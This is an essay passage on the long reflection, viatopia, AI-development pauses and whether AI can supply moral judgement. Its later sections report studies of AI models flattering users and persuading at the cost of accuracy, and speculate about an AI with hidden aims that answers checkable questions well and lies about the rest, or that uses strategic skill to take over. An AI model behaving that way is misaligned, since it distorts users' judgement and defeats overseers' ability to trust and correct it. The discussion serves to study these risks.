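The philosopher Schliesser (2023) objects in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that MacAskill and his allies act as legislators for humanity although nobody has given them that authority. MacAskill wants a plurality of values, but he also wants those values to be open-minded and exploratory. Schliesser thinks that really accepting moral disagreement would mean including people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk. If planners ignore them, they will be indignant and resist.

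In MacAskill's defence, people who want to settle space immediately don't have humanity's consent either, and waiting at least gives objectors time to be heard. But someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live may see 10,000 years of debate about it as an insult. They could reasonably ask to be left alone, and a period of reflection that kept options open would have to allow this.

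The debate might also turn into ordinary politics. When 80,000 Hours raised this with Ord, he agreed that current political discussion is far too poor. He wants a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, not a truce that reflects who happens to be powerful. He is somewhat hopeful because hardly anyone is fighting over the ideal future yet, so thoughtful people can make progress before it becomes worth fighting over. This period may be short, because once a government or company could carry out its preferred vision, it would have a reason to judge every philosophical argument by whether it helps or threatens that vision.

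There may also be no single answer to find. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some genuine values exclude one another. No city, for example, could have had both all the freedom of Athens and all the discipline of Sparta. Ord accepts that disagreement may be permanent, and says humanity would then aim for the best achievable compromise. MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and letting them trade. Each person would get two of the about 20 billion galaxies within reach.

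Humanity may not need such a long pause if AI can do much of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that, with help from AI, a few years of reflection could achieve more than humans alone would in a thousand. It also reports that Ord never intended the long reflection as an exact plan. A pause of a few years would be far easier to enforce than one of 10,000, and most of the people who agreed to it would live to see it end, but they would still have to decide how much to trust the AI.

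### From the long reflection to viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. In *Viatopia*, published by Forethought on 7 January 2026, he defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody knows what that future looks like. He compares humanity to lost travellers who may not know where they should end up but can see that climbing to higher ground would help.

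MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim straight for it. He thinks their record is bad, because later generations have found most of their ideals repellent. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much of this approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, a reformer who looked only at urgent problems might speed up AI to cure diseases and neglect the harm this could do to humanity's ability to choose well later.

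The philosopher John Rawls called things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought, primary goods. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

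He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. The society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and help people get what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn. He calls the whole list provisional.

Viatopia avoids some of the objections to the long reflection because it doesn't require a fixed period of waiting, or complete safety before any reflection begins. But it is much vaguer, and the items on the list can conflict. For example, better technology makes catastrophes easier to cause as well as to prevent. Some people would also say that some of these goods aren't useful. The Amish, for instance, refuse technologies that they think would weaken their communities, and they might not regard more technological ability as a good.

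In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared viatopia to the convention that wrote the American constitution, because the delegates fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiments. He also wants power to be spread widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and would be less likely to correct them because nobody would argue back.

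This is why he would rather several democracies develop superintelligence together than one country do it alone. If each of five democracies had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, and their fates were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. In reality democracies often weaken together, so the true chance is higher.

### Renewing a pause one month at a time

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests that a society that isn't wise enough to agree to a long reflection might still agree to a short one. The country that leads in AI could pause its most advanced work for one month. During that month, its leaders might realise that they needed another, and then perhaps several more. Each time, they would know more and have better AI to advise them.

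A constitution could work in the same way. Once people had built human-level AI with the goals they intended, the leading country could invite representatives of every nation to a convention. The delegates would have one month to write rules for matters such as the ownership of space and the rights of AI systems. If they needed longer, they could adopt a constitution that lasted for a year and meet again before it expired. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people chose to do all the thinking themselves.

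Bootstrapping is the hopeful counterpart of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a regime uses each period of power to secure a longer one. A commenter on the essay points out that rulers who want power will still want it at every stage, while people who pause to reflect may change their minds about pausing. Bootstrapping works only if a little reflection usually makes people want more, but they might instead become bored, frightened of a rival or convinced that they already know the answer.

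The AI companies' pauses in 2026 slightly weaken the case that humanity could stop and reflect before choosing. OpenAI's two pauses both ended once it had strengthened its safeguards, and neither led to a longer period of reflection. But these pauses were meant to fix problems, so they are weak evidence about a pause meant for reflection.

How often a pause must be renewed also affects its chance of lasting. Suppose every vote to continue a pause has a 98% chance of passing. A pause that needed a vote each month would have only a 9% chance of lasting ten years, because it would have to survive 119 votes. If each renewal were twice as long as the last, the pause would need only six renewals to last ten years, and would have an 89% chance of getting them all. But the last of those renewals would run for more than five years.

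This is close to the commenter's second objection, that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, may be lock-in by stages. People who would never accept a permanent constitution might accept one for a month, then a year, then ten. They might end up with a permanent one without ever having voted for it.

Another commenter expects people who favour rapid progress to see even a one-month pause as a slippery slope. They would be partly right, since the pause's supporters openly hope it will grow. If supporters hid this hope, nobody would have reason to trust their next promise. They could address the worry more honestly by stating in advance what evidence would end the pause and letting opponents help write the conditions.

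### What happens to temporary rules

Governments have long used sunset clauses, which make laws expire unless they are renewed. They have also made treaties and constitutions that were supposed to be temporary.

| Temporary rule | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British income tax, 1842 | Three years | Parliament has kept renewing it |
| Germany's Basic Law, 1949 | To last until a reunited people adopted a constitution | Germans kept it when they reunited in 1990 |
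| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 25 years, then a decision | Members made it permanent in 1995 |
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months | Parliament renewed or rewrote it until a permanent law replaced it |
| Moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the risks | Scientists replaced it with safety rules in 1975 |
| Ban on commercial whaling, 1986 | Review by 1990 | Still in force |
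| American ban on assault weapons, 1994 | Ten years | Congress let it lapse in 2004 |
| South Africa's interim constitution, 1994 | Until an elected assembly wrote a final one | The final one took effect in 1997 |
| Surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act, 2001 | Four years for sixteen provisions | Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |

Six of these nine rules lasted, in whole or in part, long past their original term. They are famous cases, not a random sample, so the proportion means little. But they show that short commitments can grow into very long ones, as supporters of bootstrapping hope. They also show why opponents of a pause would be suspicious. Countries that wanted to hunt whales found that a ban with a review date could continue for decades, and Japan left the whaling commission in 2019.

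How long a rule lasts doesn't show whether anybody thought carefully before extending it. Britain's income tax has to be renewed every year, and doing so has become a routine part of the budget. But expiry dates can force a real decision when the public is paying attention. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the American government was collecting phone records in bulk, Congress let some of the government's surveillance powers lapse for a day, then restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection.

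South Africa's interim constitution is the closest precedent for a one-year world constitution. Before the 1994 election, negotiators agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow. The newly elected parliament had two years to write it, and a constitutional court had to confirm that it followed the principles. The court sent the first draft back in September 1996 and approved a revised one in December. The deadline and the court both worked, but because the principles were binding, the negotiators had already made some of the most important choices before the main debate began.

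Scheduled reviews have often led to less change than their designers might have hoped. Since 1846, New York's constitution has required the state to ask voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise it. Voters have said no at each of the last four scheduled votes, by more than 80% in 2017. They may have been satisfied with the constitution, but they may also have feared that a convention would let powerful groups rewrite parts that voters liked.

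In 1790, James Madison objected to Jefferson's proposal that every constitution should expire after a generation. He thought a government revised so often might lose the respect that comes with age, and that its approaching end could encourage dangerous factions. A world constitution that expired every year would have both problems. Countries might spend each year preparing for the next negotiations, or for their failure.

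The most important choice in designing a pause is probably what happens if negotiators can't agree. If the pause continues by default, Hanson's small group can keep it going forever. If it ends by default, a small group that wants to resume only has to block agreement. Short pauses should probably end by default, because the people who begin them need to know they can get out. But when only the pause prevents an irreversible step, it seems safer for it to continue for a limited time while negotiators try again.

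### Which rules should be hard to change?

Keeping the future open requires some rules that people can't easily change. If any majority could abolish elections, the next majority might have no way to restore them. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord considers the principle of minimising lock-in and notes that someone might conclude humanity should lock in only that principle.

He prefers a slightly softer rule because future people might conceivably learn that a step which now looks disastrous would be for the best. He would make such steps slow or subject to a large supermajority, as constitutions already do, rather than forbid them outright.

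The strongest candidates for lasting rules are those that protect people's ability to discover and correct mistakes. They include guarantees of free criticism, regular elections, and the right to leave a society, as well as limits on how much power any person or AI system can hold. Another is a rule that nobody may act alone to take an irreversible step for all of humanity. Rules that fix a result, such as a permanent list of values or a final division of the galaxies, are much weaker candidates, because later people couldn't act on what they learned.

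The American constitution shows that procedural rules can also fix results. It protected three provisions from amendment. One, a rule about taxes, was protected only until 1808. Another prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before the same year. It did enormous harm by allowing the trade to continue for twenty years, but because it expired, Congress was able to ban the trade, and did so from the first possible day. The third, which has no expiry date, gives every state equal votes in the Senate unless the state itself agrees to fewer. As a result, California now has the same number of senators as Wyoming, although it has nearly seventy times as many people. The provisions on the slave trade and the Senate were both bargains that helped to hold the union together.

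Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. It also allows the German people to replace the whole document with a new constitution, although lawyers disagree about how far the new one could depart from the old. A government therefore can't remove these protections through a series of small amendments, but the people may still be able to reconsider everything openly.

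Requiring several decisions in a row could protect such rules without making them permanent. Suppose that three successive parliaments must all vote to repeal a ban on an irreversible step. If each has a 10% chance of voting for repeal by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three will do so. If repeal is right, and each parliament has a 90% chance of voting for it, it will pass on the first attempt about 73% of the time. A good repeal that fails can be proposed again, which makes that mistake easier to correct than an irreversible step taken in error. But if one ideology dominated all three parliaments, their mistakes would no longer be independent, and the risk could be almost as high as with a single vote.

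## Could AI supply the judgement that people lack?

Some writers hope that when parliaments all share one ideology, AI will advise them from outside it. An AI system could read everything written about a proposed treaty, look for errors in each argument and forecast the treaty's effects. A government could run thousands of copies at once. People might then get better judgement within a few years, instead of waiting centuries to grow wiser themselves.

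Moral philosophy is probably the hardest part of this work to hand over, but *Can AI do philosophy?*, by the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein (who writes as Bentham's Bulldog), gives three reasons for hope. First, philosophers rarely need experiments, so AI could make progress without waiting for laboratories. Second, evolution selected humans for having children rather than for being good at philosophy, yet they know many things they can't check directly, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago. Engineers who aim directly at good reasoning might do better. Third, if nobody can yet think of a way to train AI to do philosophy, a huge number of AI researchers could search for one.

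He puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI would probably get closer than humans even if it fell short. But his examples include the fact that the universe is old, which nearly everyone already accepts. Such examples are much weaker evidence that anyone, human or machine, can settle the questions that still divide philosophers. His view that today's models do philosophy better than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students is a personal impression.

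Forecasting is easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that AI would catch up around the end of 2026. In the summer of 2025 a system built by Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth in a forecasting tournament with several hundred entrants.

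The models in these tests are now old, so current ones probably forecast better. But most of the questions had answers within weeks or months, which is soon enough for AI to learn from them, whereas Tetlock had to wait up to 25 years to score his.

### Leaving questions for later

If AI will soon be much better at research, people may be wasting their time by studying some questions now. In February 2026 a group of AI strategists argued that their colleagues should concentrate on decisions that people will have to make before that help arrives. They guessed that AI would multiply the world's capacity for strategic research by a hundred in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. Today's work on how to divide up the galaxies would then be a tiny part of the total.

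They would postpone most work on space law, the legal system for a world with superintelligence, and the detailed treatment of digital minds. They would keep working on which checks on power AI will weaken first, whether a small group could use AI to seize a country before superintelligence exists, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. They would also do a little work on the postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

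A commenter replied that AI's help may come too late for some questions. Suppose there is a probability *p* that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, which makes an hour of work today worth a hundredth as much. Otherwise, no extra help arrives and the hour keeps its full value. The expected value of an hour's work today is then (1 − *p*) + *p*/100 of what it would be if no help were coming.

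| Chance that AI help arrives in time | Remaining value of working on the question now |
|---|---|
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 2% |

The commenter doubts that people can often be more than 90% sure that AI will make today's work on a question unnecessary. The best AI may be available only inside a company that doesn't use it for this purpose. Politicians and the public may need years to get used to an idea, so researchers would have to finish early. AI may also become excellent at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. If there is even a 10% chance that today's work will be needed, a question that seems twenty times as important as the alternatives still deserves work now.

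The strategists accepted the arithmetic but thought confidence above 90% was often reasonable. They suggested that someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space by the time anyone went to the Moon. They also said the important question is how much today's research would help in futures where AI help comes late, and they were unsure of the answer. Those futures may be worse but no easier to improve, and people may be able to make the help arrive sooner.

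Another commenter pointed out that postponing works for thinking but not for building. In five years, a government can ask an AI for a plan against engineered diseases, but it can't get five years' worth of monitoring stations all at once.

### Why philosophy may lag behind

The plan to leave hard questions for later fails if AI turns out to be bad at them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, has warned about this for years. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed whether leading AI systems will inevitably lag in philosophy and strategy compared with coding, mathematics and science.

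Dai's main reason is how engineers train AI, which requires either enormous amounts of good data or quick, easy feedback. Computers can provide that feedback on programs and formal proofs, by testing whether a program crashes or checking each step of a proof. But philosophers have no agreed method for checking answers to questions such as how to compare populations of different sizes, so nobody knows how to reward a model for getting them right. Dai thinks people first need progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well.

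In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compared the problem to image generators that were good at most things but drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Image generators have since become much better at hands, but that doesn't necessarily weaken his warning. Anyone can count fingers, so the companies could see the problem and tell when they had solved it.

Dai also describes philosophy as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, objections and replies. If every argument has three good replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 arguments (3^10). Reading them at ten minutes each would take about five years of full-time work. AI could write all of them in an afternoon, but somebody has to judge which branches are worth following. Philosophers who have read the same books often disagree about that, and many people would be tempted to let the AI make that judgement too.

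A lag in moral thinking would matter more if technology moved fast. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Suppose AI made science twenty times faster for five years but philosophy only twice as fast. People would then face a hundred years' worth of new choices with ten years' worth of new moral thinking. They might be able to upload their minds, for example, before they knew whether an uploaded person would still be the same person.

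One critic of Dai replies that nobody would employ AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics, and that the same should apply to philosophy. This assumes that employers can tell when philosophy is bad. The critic also argues that philosophy is not a special case, because AI could equally recommend economic policies that look good but are bad. That is true, but a bad economic policy eventually causes inflation or unemployment, which people notice. A mistaken theory about which minds can suffer might never cause anything its believers would recognise as a problem.

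Dai is less certain than his warnings may suggest. He has also said that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers, unlike scientists, don't have to wait for experiments.

### Flattery

Dai also worries that AI could damage people's values and judgement without anyone intending it. A system that is better at producing convincing ideas than correct ones could leave its users more confused, even while trying to please them.

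*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It used only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models' replies cleared the poster of blame in 51% of cases. Reddit voters can be mistaken too, but they have less reason to flatter the poster.

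The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some got a model that endorsed their actions and the rest got one that didn't. The people with the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

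The quarrels were small, the researchers measured people's intentions rather than their actions, and companies have since replaced the models. But companies still have an incentive to please users, and if users prefer an adviser that agrees with them, training an AI on their ratings may make it more flattering. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected many kinds of people, so there is little reason to expect presidents to be immune. A president who wanted to make his party's constitution permanent could ask several AI systems about the plan and keep consulting the one that praised it.

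### Persuasion

AI can also change people's minds when it disagrees with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mainly from Oxford University and the British government's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI that argued for it. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

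| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions both sides would argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in these two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

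The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. A parliament could apply this finding by requiring short answers from its AI advisers and giving members time to check them, but it would then lose some of the benefit of the advisers' knowledge.

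These experiments can't show whether the AI was right, because it argued for positions that other people had picked. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

Good advice is harder to recognise when advisers are more persuasive. Suppose somebody has no idea whether a claim is true and asks an adviser who will argue for it whether or not it is. If this adviser would convince them 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, being convinced should raise their confidence from 50% to 75%. If a more persuasive adviser would convince them 95% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it is false, being convinced should raise their confidence only to 53%. They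 will probably feel at least as sure after talking to the second adviser, though they have much less reason to be.

The same problem affects tests of moral reasoning that rely on readers' opinions. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from the model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column written by a professional philosopher. The model's advice may be good, but a persuasive adviser with bad values would also score well on a test of readers' approval.

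### Pause now, or once AI can help?

Dai would pause AI development as soon as possible. People could use the time to work on metaphilosophy, find ways to make AI better at philosophy and perhaps increase human intelligence. He thinks that by continuing development, humanity is permanently giving up chances to make the transition to advanced AI go better.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, would wait longer. He proposes that the United States commit now to the one-month pause and constitutional convention described earlier, to start when AI crosses an agreed threshold. Technical benchmarks would define the threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had reached it. He wants the pause to come early enough to avoid catastrophe but late enough for advanced AI to help the delegates think.

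Dai finds it surprising that MacAskill doesn't want to pause immediately, given MacAskill's low estimate of how good the future will be. Dai also questions MacAskill's hope that a society can arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. He objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most lack the ability or training to reflect well on their values, and that people often adopt moral views to gain status. He thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough for everyone to accept. That much agreement may not be necessary, because people can agree on a fair procedure without agreeing on philosophy, as they do when they accept an election result.

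Another participant guessed that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help solve the problems. If so, it would be worth waiting as long as a later pause was more than a tenth as likely as an early one. A 4% chance of a later pause, for example, would be slightly better than a 30% chance of one now. Dai answers that people need not choose between the two. An early pause would create the inspectors, treaties and habits that a later one needs, and researchers could use it to make sure that AI was good at philosophy by the second pause. Otherwise, he fears, human-level AI will mainly speed up science, coding and the manipulation of people.

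The later pause may also be much less likely. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, accepts that an immediate pause would be hard but thinks a pause at human level would be harder still. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, because by the time AI reaches human level its dangers might be clearer, but far more people would depend on it.

An early pause seems more justified if AI's philosophical ability will lag, because the expected help would then never arrive. If AI becomes good at philosophy along with everything else, MacAskill's timing looks better. Nobody has strong evidence about which will happen, and the experiments on flattery and persuasion show only that the danger Dai describes exists on a small scale.

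### If nobody pauses

Dai's second plan, which he suggests in *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (February 2026), is to make AI better at high-level strategy, meaning the choice of what to attempt. A good enough AI strategist might conclude that it was too dangerous for AI to keep improving itself, and help people arrange a worldwide pause. He thinks this may be easier than making AI good at philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and engineers can build on AI's existing skill at smaller plans. Someone with a large budget could start by asking such a system which questions they should ask it.

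He warns that the plan would backfire if the AI had bad aims, because it would then be better at taking over. One commenter points out that plenty of people already understand that a race to superintelligence is unwise, and they still can't stop it. Better advice would help only if the rivals trusted it. If an American AI advised the United States and China to slow down, the Chinese government might reasonably distrust it because of who had trained it. Another commenter therefore wants advisers whose reasoning people in different countries can check. A company could also train its AI to stop objecting.

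MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing now, whether or not a pause happens. They list several challenges of a sudden acceleration, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship, a rush to grab resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. They argue that people can't always leave these to future AI. People may face some dangerous decisions before they have AI they can trust for advice.

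Some optimists would still let AI do much of the thinking. One told Dai that today's AI already reasons better about philosophy than the politicians, billionaires and voters who will otherwise decide. That may well be true, but these people would choose which AI to consult. Dai points out that different systems could give different people different answers, and asks what answers Elon Musk gets about philosophy from his own chatbot, Grok.

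### Proposals for wiser machines

Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024) that current AI systems are weakest at metacognition, or managing their own thinking. A doctor, for instance, may know a rule for treating fevers, but she also needs to notice when a patient doesn't fit it, ask what she might be missing and know when to call a specialist. The researchers expect AI with these skills to cope better with unfamiliar situations, explain itself more clearly and cooperate more safely.

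Better metacognition would help with some of the failures already described. An AI adviser that tracked its own uncertainty might refuse to give a confident answer about the next million years, and one that took other people's perspectives might ask how the other person in a quarrel felt. But this would be only a partial remedy, because an AI could accurately estimate its uncertainty about which moral theory is right and still have no way to find out.

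*Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the competition, run by the research group AI Impacts, attracted 90 entries. Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000 for essays arguing that much of wisdom consists of stored results from past trial and error, such as customs and proverbs, rather than solutions worked out on the spot. He expects this kind of wisdom to matter less when the world changes quickly, because the old results no longer fit.

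The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, objected that following inherited practices is wise only when a person understands why those practices deserve trust. Otherwise it may be superstition. Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, argued against making AI "wise" at all. If wise advice rests on intuitions that the adviser can't justify, people have to take it on faith, so he would prefer AI that reasons carefully in steps they can check. This seems right for a permanent decision, even if it means ignoring some good intuitions.

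Other entrants proposed more modest tools. Gabriel Recchia wanted researchers to build collections of examples for training AI to spot errors and misleading statements. Maximilian Noichl's essay, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, describes a trial in which AI searched 1,025 philosophy articles and extracted the positions they discussed, as a step towards a map of the field. Such a map could show people which objections nobody has answered, though it wouldn't settle any argument.

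In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses to shape the character of its models. The constitution expresses the hope that AI can help civilisation become wiser, stronger and more compassionate. It also says that humanity need not get everything about the transition to advanced AI right but must avoid mistakes it can't recover from. For now, it therefore asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even above its own wider ethical judgement. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have mistaken values without knowing it. If Claude sees a moral question more clearly than people do, the constitution asks it to persuade them by legitimate argument.

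If the AI really is wiser, this policy may lead people to reject good advice. But they can usually change their minds later, whereas they might never recover from an AI that acted on bad values and could not be corrected. The document describes what Anthropic wants, and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests are a reason to doubt that training achieves it.

### Who could check the answer?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people can quickly find the two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. If an AI advised humanity to settle other galaxies now, or never to settle them, nobody could confirm the advice that way.

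Bentham's Bulldog suggests building up to such questions gradually. People can often recognise better philosophy than they could write, so human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agreed with the conclusions. The best systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. Fin Moorhouse, who discussed the idea with him on a Forethought podcast, doubts that it would work well enough.

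Errors could build up over successive rounds. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of rewarding something that merely looks like good philosophy, and that later graders learn the same mistake and so never notice it. The chance of completing ten rounds without such an error is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The people who started the process could not tell whether an error had occurred, because by then they would no longer understand the arguments well enough.

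The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a different check, which Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising. Engineers would train many AI systems to reason in different ways. Some would rely on intuitions about particular cases, for example, and others on simple general theories. The engineers would test them all on mathematics, science and forecasting questions with known answers, then put the philosophical questions to the most successful systems. If systems that reason very differently gave the same answer, that would be some evidence that it was right.

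This would at least remove systems that reason badly about everything. But the habits that make somebody good at physics may not make them good at ethics, where the result can depend on which intuitions they start with. Agreement between systems would also be weaker evidence than it seemed if they had learned from the same books. Several AI systems trained only on Roman writings might reason in different ways and still agree that slavery was acceptable.

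All these checks assume that the AI is trying to give an honest answer. A system with hidden aims could do well on every question that people can check and lie only about the rest. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Irving thinks the companies' plans for aligning AI might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence they will keep working when systems go from human-level to superhuman.

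It is easier to trust AI to criticise plans than to trust answers that people can't check. If an AI reports that two clauses of a proposed world constitution contradict each other, lawyers can check by reading them. A deceptive AI could still mislead people by criticising plans selectively, so it would be safer to have rival systems from different companies criticise every plan. But a plan can still be wrong even if none of them finds a flaw that people can understand.

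People would eventually have to decide what to do with advice they can't understand. If they accept only what they understand, AI can correct their mistakes and show them arguments they had missed, but it can't take them far beyond their own judgement. If they also accept advice they don't understand, they will be relying on how well the AI answered easier questions.
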